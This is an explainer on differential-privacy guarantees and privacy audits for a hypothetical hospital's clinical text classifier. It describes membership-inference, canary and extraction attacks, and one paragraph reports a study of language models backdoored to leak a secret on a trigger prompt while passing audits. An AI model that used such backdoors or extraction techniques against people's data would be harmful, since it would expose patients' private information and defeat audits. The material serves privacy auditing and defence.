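Splitting a privacy budget over two stages can also lower a model's score. Dufour and Duncan compared direct training with a design in which the outputs of two private teacher models, each with half the epsilon, trained a smaller final model. At epsilon = 2, the teacher design scored 0.22 and direct training scored 0.26, but at epsilon = 6, the teacher design scored 0.33 and direct training scored 0.30. They calculated the total epsilon by adding the teachers' epsilons, so a shared accountant would have allowed less noise for the same total.

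Some clinical tasks lose much less performance under DP-SGD. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), hospital data sites trained a shared model on patient records, and DP-SGD lowered its AUC only from 0.898 to 0.896. Other measures fell more, so AUC alone understates the damage. That task used structured records, so the model didn't have to learn word embeddings. The hospital can estimate how much performance its own model would lose by testing on public medical text before using any privacy budget on patient data.

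### Proving that the non-private step matters little

Hu and colleagues leave the earlier step without noise and calculate how much it adds to the privacy loss. They start from two sensitivities of that step, which are how many other records change when one record does and the greatest distance any of them moves. The product of the two, τ, bounds how far the dataset can move in total.

The private stage then needs a guarantee for datasets that differ slightly in many records, which smooth Rényi differential privacy provides. It bounds the Rényi divergence between the outputs on any two datasets whose records differ by a total distance of at most τ, even if every record differs. For noisy gradient descent, such a bound exists if the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in a record causes at most a proportionally small change in its gradient.

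The proof connects the two processed datasets through a third. The original datasets, D₁ and D₂, differ only in one patient's record. The third dataset contains that patient's record as processed for D₁ and everyone else's as processed for D₂. It differs from the processed D₂ in one record, so the ordinary guarantee applies. It differs from the processed D₁ only by small movements that add up to at most τ, so the smooth guarantee applies. A form of the triangle inequality for Rényi divergence combines the two bounds, but each must be evaluated at about twice the order.

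#### A worked case: principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) of word counts is a classical way to make word vectors, so the hospital could use this method directly. It would count words from a fixed public dictionary, scale each note's counts to length 1, and keep the top principal components.

Replacing one note changes the directions slightly, and that moves all n notes, so the first sensitivity is n. Hu and colleagues show that no note moves further than

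4(3n + 2) / (n(n − 1)g)

where g is the gap in share of variance after the last direction that PCA keeps. Multiplying by n gives τ, which is about 12/g for 60,000 notes. A larger dataset does not help, because each note moves less but more notes move.

For noisy gradient descent with a noise setting ε, the ordinary Rényi parameter at order a is 2aε², and the smooth one is aτ²ε²/2. At twice the order these become 4aε² and aτ²ε². For orders of 11 and above, the combined parameter is at most

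1.05 × aε² × (4 + τ²)

The roughly ninefold rise in ε is the best case, with one direction and g = 1, but word vectors need many directions. The shares of variance add up to at most 1, so the 60th largest share and the gap after it are each at most 1/60. Keeping 60 directions therefore makes τ at least 720 and multiplies ε by more than 500. The bound is finite and far better than counting all 60,000 notes as one person's data, but the hospital could not publish it as a meaningful guarantee.

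The gap also depends on the private notes, and the guarantee must hold even for datasets where the gap is tiny. Hu and colleagues handle this with propose-test-release. The hospital proposes a lower limit for the gap and works out how many notes would have to change before the gap fell below it. It adds noise to that number and trains only if the result exceeds ln(2/δ)/ε, which is about 24 notes with ε = 0.5 for this test and the hospital's δ. The test adds its own ε to the total, and if the dataset fails it, the hospital gets no model.

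#### Why this does not extend to trained embeddings

Hu and colleagues leave pretrained neural feature extractors to future work. PCA has an exact solution, and known theorems limit how far that solution can turn when the data change a little, but neural network training has neither. Removing one note changes an early update and therefore the starting point of every later one, and nobody has a useful worst-case limit on where the weights end up. The classifier presents the same difficulty, because Hu and colleagues rely on a smooth loss with a known constant. Simple models such as logistic regression have one, but a deep classifier may have no small constant that anyone can prove.

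Their result for DP-SGD with random batches also specifies the required noise only up to an unknown constant, so like Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper, it shows how privacy scales but doesn't give the hospital a number to publish.

### Releasing only a part that never touched the private weights

Jiang and colleagues accept that pretraining on private data has no privacy guarantee, and they let information from that stage reach the released model only through noise. Their model is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns codes back into images. Generating new images requires only the decoder.

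1. Shuffle the training images and split them into 2,500 groups.
2. On each group, train an encoder and a decoder together, without noise. Keep the encoder and throw away the decoder.
3. Start a new decoder from random weights, which contain no information about the images.
4. For each update, pick one group at random along with its encoder, and compute the average gradient of the new decoder on a batch from that group.
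5. Clip this average to length C, add noise with standard deviation σC, and update the decoder.
6. Release the decoder and nothing else.

Clipping the whole batch's gradient caps the sensitivity at 2C, even though one record can influence every gradient in the batch through its group's encoder. Splitting the data into groups limits that influence to the updates that draw the record's group, instead of every update.

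On the MNIST digits, the method produced a decoder with epsilon = 10 at delta = 0.00001. A classifier trained only on the decoder's digits recognised 81.2% of real ones, compared with 99.3% for a classifier trained on real digits. Other private generators scored between 63% and 83.2%, so private pretraining showed no clear advantage.

Whole-batch clipping is the main drawback. If the hospital made 100 groups of 600 notes and kept its 10,000 updates, it would need noise of about 8C to keep epsilon near its present value. In ordinary DP-SGD, the gradients of 600 notes can add up to 600C, against noise of 4C. With whole-batch clipping they add up to at most C, against noise of 8C, so the signal relative to the noise can be 1,200 times weaker. More groups would allow less noise, but each encoder would then learn from fewer notes.

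Jiang and colleagues keep training the encoders without noise during the later updates because freezing them gave worse results. Each encoder's state then depends on which earlier updates drew its group. This hidden state does not fit the standard privacy accountant's assumption that, once the earlier outputs are known, each update depends only on a fresh random draw. Freezing the encoders avoids this mismatch.

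The main obstacle for the hospital is that its classifier needs an embedding to read notes, whereas a decoder needs only a random code as input. The hospital would instead have to release a private generator of synthetic notes and train its classifier on those notes. Dufour and Duncan trained a classifier on synthetic notes from a generator that they had trained with DP-SGD. It scored about 0.22 at every epsilon from 2 to 6, less than half the score without privacy.

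### Protecting less than the whole record

The hospital can also keep its pipeline and claim a weaker guarantee, such as differential privacy for labels only. This treats the text as public and compares datasets that differ in one patient's label. The hospital already has this guarantee for its billing codes, with an epsilon of about 2.0, if the embedding learned nothing from them. The guarantee doesn't protect the contents of a patient's note or the fact that the patient was in the data.

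A guarantee can also cover only chosen attributes, such as names and other identifying details. If a fixed program replaces the names in each note with placeholders before any other step, the embedding doesn't depend on the replaced names. The guarantee doesn't cover the names the program will miss, or a rare combination of illnesses that identifies someone just as well.

*DP-IPI* (2026) goes further by looking for indirect identifiers in clinical text, which are details that point to a person without naming them. It rewrites only those details with differentially private noise, because adding noise to a whole note can change the examination or diagnosis it reports and make the note useless or dangerous. But passages that the detector does not mark get no protection.

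Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, formalize such promises. The data owner lists its secrets and which examples contain them, and this list is treated as public. For each secret, the guarantee has two numbers, p and r. An attacker who could guess the secret with probability at most p before seeing the model can guess it with probability at most r afterward. Secrets can have different limits, and the definition lets the rest of an example leak. In their experiments, choosing and weighting examples to suit the definition cut the noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with running DP-SGD on the whole dataset.

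The definition works best for secrets with many possible values. If a patient's postcode is one of 1,000 equally likely ones, a guarantee with epsilon = 4 keeps an attacker's chance of guessing it below about 5.5%, although the same epsilon allows accurate membership inference. Much of what a hospital must protect is a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a patient has HIV. An attacker may start with a 50% chance of guessing such a secret, and epsilon = 4 allows that chance to rise to 98%.

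Ganesh and colleagues designed the definition for a company that trains on its own code and can decide which risks to accept. They give a hospital and its patients as a case where the trainer and the people at risk are different parties, and where law or ethics usually requires strong protection. They also think that deciding what counts as a secret, and finding every example that contains it, is perhaps the hardest part in practice. Even under a narrower definition, if changing the secret in one note would change the embedding table, the table also needs a guarantee for that secret.

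### Wording the claim

For the hospital, a public embedding with a public word list is the best place to start. It costs the 60,000 patients nothing in epsilon, and the hospital can check beforehand whether the source is one it can defend. If the classifier is then too inaccurate, training the embedding privately on a medical dictionary is the next thing to try. Until it has made one of these changes, the hospital has to describe the pipeline it actually has. This sentence would mislead its patients:

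> Our AI was trained on patient notes with differential privacy (ε = 1.26), so it cannot reveal whether your note was used.

The epsilon of 1.26 is correct for one stage, but readers will apply it to the whole model. The word "cannot" is also wrong, because an attacker could do somewhat better than chance even if that epsilon held for the whole model.

Besides epsilon, the reporting checklist in *How to DP-fy ML*, the guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, asks developers to state which uses of the data the guarantee covers, what they release, the privacy unit, the definition of neighbours, the accountant, and whether the training code meets the accountant's assumptions, especially about sampling. It also asks about hyperparameter tuning. *VaultGemma* is a good example of most of this. It reports epsilon, delta, the privacy unit, the non-private tokenizer, the zero-out definition of neighbours,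 Poisson sampling with batches cut or padded to a fixed size, and the use of Google's numerical accountant.

An accurate statement for the hospital's present pipeline would be:

> We are releasing a text classifier and the word embedding it uses, both made from the same 60,000 patient notes, one per patient. We made the embedding, including its word list, without differential privacy, so the released model as a whole has no differential-privacy guarantee for these patients. We trained the classifier with DP-SGD, using a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 updates, and included each note in each batch independently with probability 0.01. If the embedding is held fixed, the moments accountant gives this stage a differential-privacy guarantee of ε = 1.26 and δ = 0.00001 for adding or removing one patient's note. The guarantee covers a single training run, whose settings we chose without using the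 notes.

The hospital can include the last sentence only if it is true. If it tried ten learning rates on the notes, it has to give an epsilon that covers all ten runs. It could also add the parameter μ of Gaussian differential privacy, which Gomez and colleagues recommend because it describes the whole curve of epsilon and delta in one number. For the classifier stage, μ is about 0.25. At worst, telling whether a note was in the data is as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with means about a quarter of a standard deviation apart.

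If the hospital switches to a public embedding, it can name the embedding's source instead of stating that the embedding was trained without differential privacy. It can also drop the condition that the embedding is held fixed, and apply the ε of 1.26 to everything it releases.

Most patients will never read the technical version. For them, the hospital could write: "We used your note in two steps. The second step limits what anyone can learn about you from the model. The first step, which built the model's word list, has no such limit, and the list may contain rare words from your note."

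## What attacks find when epsilon is large or infinite

The hospital's released model has no finite epsilon, and training the classifier at sigma = 0.5 would give even that stage an epsilon near 50. Neither fact shows that anyone can recover a patient's note. The hospital can find out more by attacking its own model. A successful attack proves a leak and puts a lower bound on the true epsilon, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

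### One planted secret

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment that did most to make large epsilons look harmless. They added one sentence, "the random number is" followed by nine random digits, to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small language model on the text. A planted secret like this is called a canary. They then compared the probability the trained model assigned to the true number with the probabilities it assigned to the other possible numbers.

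Their measure is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

Rank 1 is the most probable candidate. With a billion possible numbers, exposure can reach about 30. If the model has learned nothing about the canary, the canary's rank is random and the median exposure is 1. Each additional point halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try.

The last column of the table shows exposure as the share of candidates at least as probable as the true number. RMSProp is a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

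| Training | Epsilon | Test loss | Exposure | Candidates at least as probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 | 47% |
| Private, RMSProp | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 | 20% |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 | 23% |
| Private, RMSProp | 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 | 11% |
| Private, RMSProp | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Private, plain SGD | infinite | 2.11 | 3.6 | 8% |
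| No noise or clipping, plain SGD | none | 1.86 | 9.5 | 0.14% |
| No noise or clipping, RMSProp | none | 1.17 | 31.0 | the true number only |

Carlini and colleagues could extract the number only from the last model. (Its exposure is above 30 because they estimated it from a fitted curve, which has no upper limit.) With an epsilon of a billion, the model's test loss was 8% higher than without differential privacy, and the canary was barely more probable than a random number. They concluded that a little noise and clipping gives substantial protection, even when epsilon is too large for a meaningful theoretical guarantee.

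The row with infinite epsilon is weaker evidence than it looks. That model was trained with plain SGD, so the fair comparison is with the exposure of 9.5, not 31.0. Its high test loss also means that it had learned less than any other model.

The differences among the private rows may also be due to chance. A random rank gives an exposure of 3.6 or more 8% of the time, so at least one of seven models would reach it in nearly half of such experiments. But all seven exposures are above 1, the median for a random rank, which would happen by chance only once in 128 experiments if the runs were independent. All seven models may have memorized the canary slightly, but one canary inserted once is too little evidence to tell.

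A model can leak information about a code even when extraction fails. The exposure of 9.5 lets an attacker narrow a billion candidates to about 1.4 million, which would matter a lot if they could test guesses elsewhere. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks planted codes against alternatives because the ranking can pick up slight memorization that doesn't appear in the model's generated answers.

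Ranking can also miss secrets that a model will reveal. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built language models that passed the usual loss-based audits but printed a secret word for word when given one reserved trigger prompt. Only someone who controls the training run can build such a model, so this is a concern for buyers of someone else's model but not for the hospital, which trains its own.

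### Attacks on classifiers

Carlini and colleagues tested only models that generate text. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) attacked classifiers, which are closer to the hospital's model. They trained models on 10,000 records with epsilon values from 0.01 to 1,000, and scored each attack by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate.

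In one attack, the attacker trains five "shadow" models of the same design on similar data to learn how confidence scores differ between training records and new ones. With Rényi accounting and an epsilon of 1,000, this attack scored 28 percentage points against a neural network trained on small photographs, and 8 points against a logistic regression, a much simpler model, trained on the same photographs.

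Overfitting probably explains most of the difference. Without noise, the network classified every training image correctly but only 16.8% of new ones, while the logistic regression classified 22.5% of training images and 15.5% of new ones correctly. A second attack, which guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below the average training loss, scored 40 points against the network at epsilon = 1,000.

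So an epsilon that would count as tiny in the lower half of Carlini's table still allowed a large leak here. The two experiments don't conflict, because a large epsilon guarantees neither leakage nor protection, and what leaks depends on the model, the data and the attack. Jayaraman and Evans found no epsilon at which the network had both acceptable accuracy and meaningful privacy. They also warn that their results show only a lower limit on leakage, since later attackers may do better.

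### Giving the attacker more power

Nasr and colleagues asked how much of the gap between measured leakage and the proven epsilon comes from weak attacks. Their procedure was to pick two neighbouring datasets, train a model on one of them, let the attacker guess which, and repeat. The definition of differential privacy, turned round, converts the results into a lower limit:

ε ≥ ln( (true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate )

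To rule out luck, Nasr and colleagues calculate epsilon from the lowest true-positive rate and the highest false-positive rate compatible with the trials at 95% confidence. For an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 4, an ordinary membership attack had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The raw rates would put epsilon at about 2.1, but with the allowance for luck they could demonstrate only 0.31. Much of the gap between 0.31 and 4 therefore comes from statistical uncertainty.

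The allowance also limits the epsilon a test can demonstrate. An attacker who guesses correctly in all 1,000 trials shows only that epsilon is at least 5.60, so a test of this size cannot distinguish an epsilon of 6 from an infinite one.

They gave the attacker more powers step by step:

1. The attacker queries the finished model about an ordinary record.
2. The attacker designs the record to be as easy to detect as possible.
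3. The attacker also sees the model after every update.
4. The attacker replaces the record with a new one at each update.
5. The attacker inserts a gradient directly, without any record behind it.
6. The attacker also chooses all the other data and a learning rate of zero, so that nothing but the noise can hide the inserted gradient.

With all of these powers, the attacker demonstrated an epsilon of 3.6, and the proven value was 4. Nasr and colleagues say this refutes the general claim that a model with a huge epsilon is safe because its measured exposure is negligible.

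Whether it refutes the hope for a particular model depends on who the attacker is. An outsider with the hospital's finished classifier has the first power and perhaps the second. If several hospitals trained a model together by exchanging gradients, a dishonest partner would have the fifth.

### Why ordinary attackers fall short of the bound

There are several explanations for the remaining gap, and each depends on assumptions that differential privacy was designed to avoid.

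Real attackers usually know less than the definition of differential privacy allows, which is every record but one. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues compute a second epsilon for an attacker who knows only a pool of people twice the size of the dataset, from which the dataset was drawn at random. In one simulation, the ordinary epsilon was 28.5 and the second was 2.14, which caps this attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether someone is in the dataset at about 89%. With homogeneous data, the second epsilon was closer to zero.

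That simulation used six records, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. It covers a mechanism that makes a single noisy choice from a list, and their other analysis covers one noisy average, so neither covers DP-SGD. The hospital's pool might be the residents of its town, but the assumption fails once an attacker learns who else was a patient. Unlike ordinary epsilons, the second epsilons don't add up over several releases, and Lowy and colleagues don't recommend them as a substitute.

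A second explanation is that some attacks have harder goals than membership inference. Che and colleagues prove a limit on how often an attacker can recover a secret in full. As with the postcode and the HIV status, the limit is tighter for secrets that are harder to guess. Ignoring delta, an attacker at epsilon = 5.26 can recover a random nine-digit number at most 193 times as often as by blind guessing, or about once in five million attempts. The limit is once in 45,000 at epsilon = 10 and nearly one half at epsilon = 20. The secrets in the first three rows of Carlini's table are therefore safe in theory too, but from epsilon = 89 on, the limit rules nothing out.

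*Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-Level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) bounds how well an attacker can guess a record's membership or one of its attributes, using the training settings without first computing an epsilon. Both bounds still assume that the attacker sees the weights after every update. The attribute bound also depends on the data, so it would not protect a patient in a different dataset.

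The third explanation concerns the assumption that the attacker sees every update. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates epsilon for an attacker who sees only the final model. It assumes that the loss is linear in the weights, so a record's gradient stays the same throughout training. The final weights then contain only the sum of the noisy updates, and the attacker has to find the record in that sum.

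For the hospital, a patient's note enters about 100 batches, so it shifts the sum by about 100C. The noise from 10,000 updates adds up to a standard deviation of 100 × sigma × C. At sigma = 4, the shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, the same separation that the full accounting gives, so hiding the intermediate models doesn't improve the guarantee. At sigma = 0.5, the shift is two standard deviations, which gives an epsilon of about 10.5, compared with 49 from the moments accountant. The two differ because, with so little noise, someone who watches each update can pick out the batches that contain the note, but someone who sees only the sum can't.

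The estimate by Steinke and colleagues assumes linear losses, which neural networks don't have, and they construct artificial cases in which it is too low. They present it as a heuristic that predicts audit results well. The hospital could use it to decide whether a noisy run is worth testing, but can't publish it as a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues found that seeing all the intermediate models helped their attacker only slightly. But that attacker averaged the record's loss over the updates or took the maximum, which is a poor way to look for single batches.

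### Two tests of VaultGemma with different answers

Google's private language model has a small epsilon, but it is an example of how much a test result depends on the test. For *VaultGemma*, the team drew about a million passages uniformly from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They found no exact matches, and none within an edit distance of 10%. The earlier, non-private Gemma models all produced matches at detectable rates.

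In the 2026 workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran almost the same test on different text. They used 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection, and have only one continuation there.

| Model | Exact continuations | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
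| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8%. Audit tools such as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) account for repeated attempts by measuring the chance that a passage appears at least once in n attempts.

Both results can be right. Most passages in a uniform sample occur once, and models rarely memorize those. The passages from the Pile are repeated, and VaultGemma's guarantee weakens with every repeat. At eleven sequences, delta passes 1 and the rule for k records guarantees nothing. A text with five copies in the Pile may have had many more in Google's data. Diwan and colleagues can't check this or whether a given passage was in the training data. A good model can also complete some stock phrases without having seen them. But one of their examples is a hash, a string of effectively random characters,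 and the model reproduced its second half exactly, which it could not have done by guessing.

They also looked for personal information by sending 200 prompts such as "You can call {name} at", with common first names filled in. In 2 cases (1%), a web search confirmed that the details the model gave belonged to a real person. In the example they print, the model gave a council employee's full name, employer and the council's web address.

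The 1% is unreliable. Six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and repeating a prompt gives the same answer because the researchers always took the model's most probable one. The two cases could even be one case found twice. Diwan and colleagues say this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because a public employee's details may appear on many pages, or a plausible guess may happen to be true. These results don't violate the guarantee, but they show that "no memorization detected" doesn't mean the model will never print a real person's details.

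### Secrets that appear many times

In a newer audit, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) varied repetition directly by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They trained four models in three ways: ordinarily, with clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at epsilon = 5. The attacker knew the text before each secret and had to get the model to produce the secret. The table shows results for one number of copies per model.

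| Model | Copies of each secret | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 50 | 45.8% | about 45% | 0% |

Clipping alone delayed extraction in two models, had no effect in VaultGemma and made things worse in Gemma 3. This corrects the lesson people drew from *The Secret Sharer*, where the canary occurred once. VaultGemma's private pretraining didn't protect the new secrets either, as expected, since its guarantee covers only its pretraining data.

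With DP-SGD, the attacker recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even though the guarantee for a secret with 50 copies has an epsilon of 250, which is too large for meaningful protection. The attacker still recovered none with ten random attempts per secret, or when epsilon was raised to 8. DP-SGD also reduced accuracy on a test with three possible answers. Llama fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma fell to 32%, which is what guessing would give. The models had learned so little from their fine-tuning data that they had little to leak.

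Noor and colleagues also tested whether the usual membership scores could predict which secrets an attacker would extract. For the models trained without noise, the best score reached an AUC of 0.69, and a recent membership attack reached only 0.54, little better than chance. A hospital that tests only for membership could therefore miss names that are at risk of extraction.

### Testing the hospital's embedding

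The first test needs no statistics. For every word in the embedding table, the hospital counts how often the word occurs in the notes. It then checks, for each patient whose note contains the word, whether removing that patient's occurrences would bring the count below the minimum of five. This produces a list of patients whose note alone decides whether some word, such as the surname Featherstonehaugh, has a row in the table. If anyone is on the list, the table leaks, regardless of the results of other tests.

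Even after the hospital deletes the listed words, whether a word appears in the cleaned table can still depend on one patient's note. Suppose a rare name occurs five times in each of two notes. Neither note decides the name's row, so the name stays. Without the first patient's note, the second note would decide the row, and the hospital would delete the name.

The second test looks for links between words. The hospital writes notes for 200 invented patients, each with a made-up first name and surname that occur together 5, 10 or 20 times, and trains a test copy of the embedding with these notes added. For each first name, it ranks all 200 surnames by how similar their vectors are to the first name's vector. The exposure formula still applies, with similarity in place of probability. The maximum is log₂ 200, about 7.6, and an embedding table that didn't link the names would give a median near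 1. The hospital's median will probably be much higher, since Abdalla and colleagues matched names in clinical embeddings in a similar way.

The test copy is for the hospital's own use, and it should build the table for release without the invented notes.

### Testing the classifier

For the classifier, the hospital can write 1,000 invented notes with deliberately wrong billing codes, which make them easy to detect, and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, it guesses from the model's loss which notes were in. It should do this twice:

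1. With an embedding built without any of the 1,000 notes. This tests the DP-SGD code. At sigma = 4 the accounting allows a true-positive rate of at most 1.9% at 1% false positives, and a difference between the two rates of at most 10 points at any threshold. With about 500 notes on each side, chance can add roughly 6 points, so a difference well above 16 points means that there is a fault in the code or in the accountant's settings.
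2. With an embedding rebuilt from the real notes and the invented notes that the coin chose. No theorem limits this result. Any increase over the first run is an estimate of what the embedding adds to the leak through the classifier.

The 6-point margin depends on the guesses being independent, which is only roughly true when all the notes share one model. The hospital should repeat the second run with attacks that exploit the embedding, such as replacing a rare name with a made-up word and comparing the scores, because a loss-based attack may miss what they find.

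These runs use the real notes, so if the hospital publishes the results or acts on them, it has to account for the runs as it would for tuning runs. Rehearsing on public medical text is enough to find faults in the code, but it can't show which real patients' names are in the table.

### What a clean result would allow the hospital to say

Suppose the hospital has replaced its embedding with a public one that it adjusted to the notes without noise, so that it still has no finite epsilon. It repeats the name test with 200 invented patients, and the most similar surname is the right one for a single patient, which is what blind guessing would achieve on average. It could then write:

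> We added 200 invented patients to a test copy of this model and tried to use the word vectors to match their first names to their surnames. One match was correct, as we would expect from guessing. This suggests that the same attack would succeed for fewer than about 2.4% of names like these. We have not proved any limit on other attacks.

The 2.4% is the 95% upper limit for one success in 200, and it applies to names that occur as often as the invented ones did. The hospital can't use this result to state an epsilon or call the model differentially private. It should also date the statement and repeat the test when better attacks appear, because people will be able to use those attacks on the published model.
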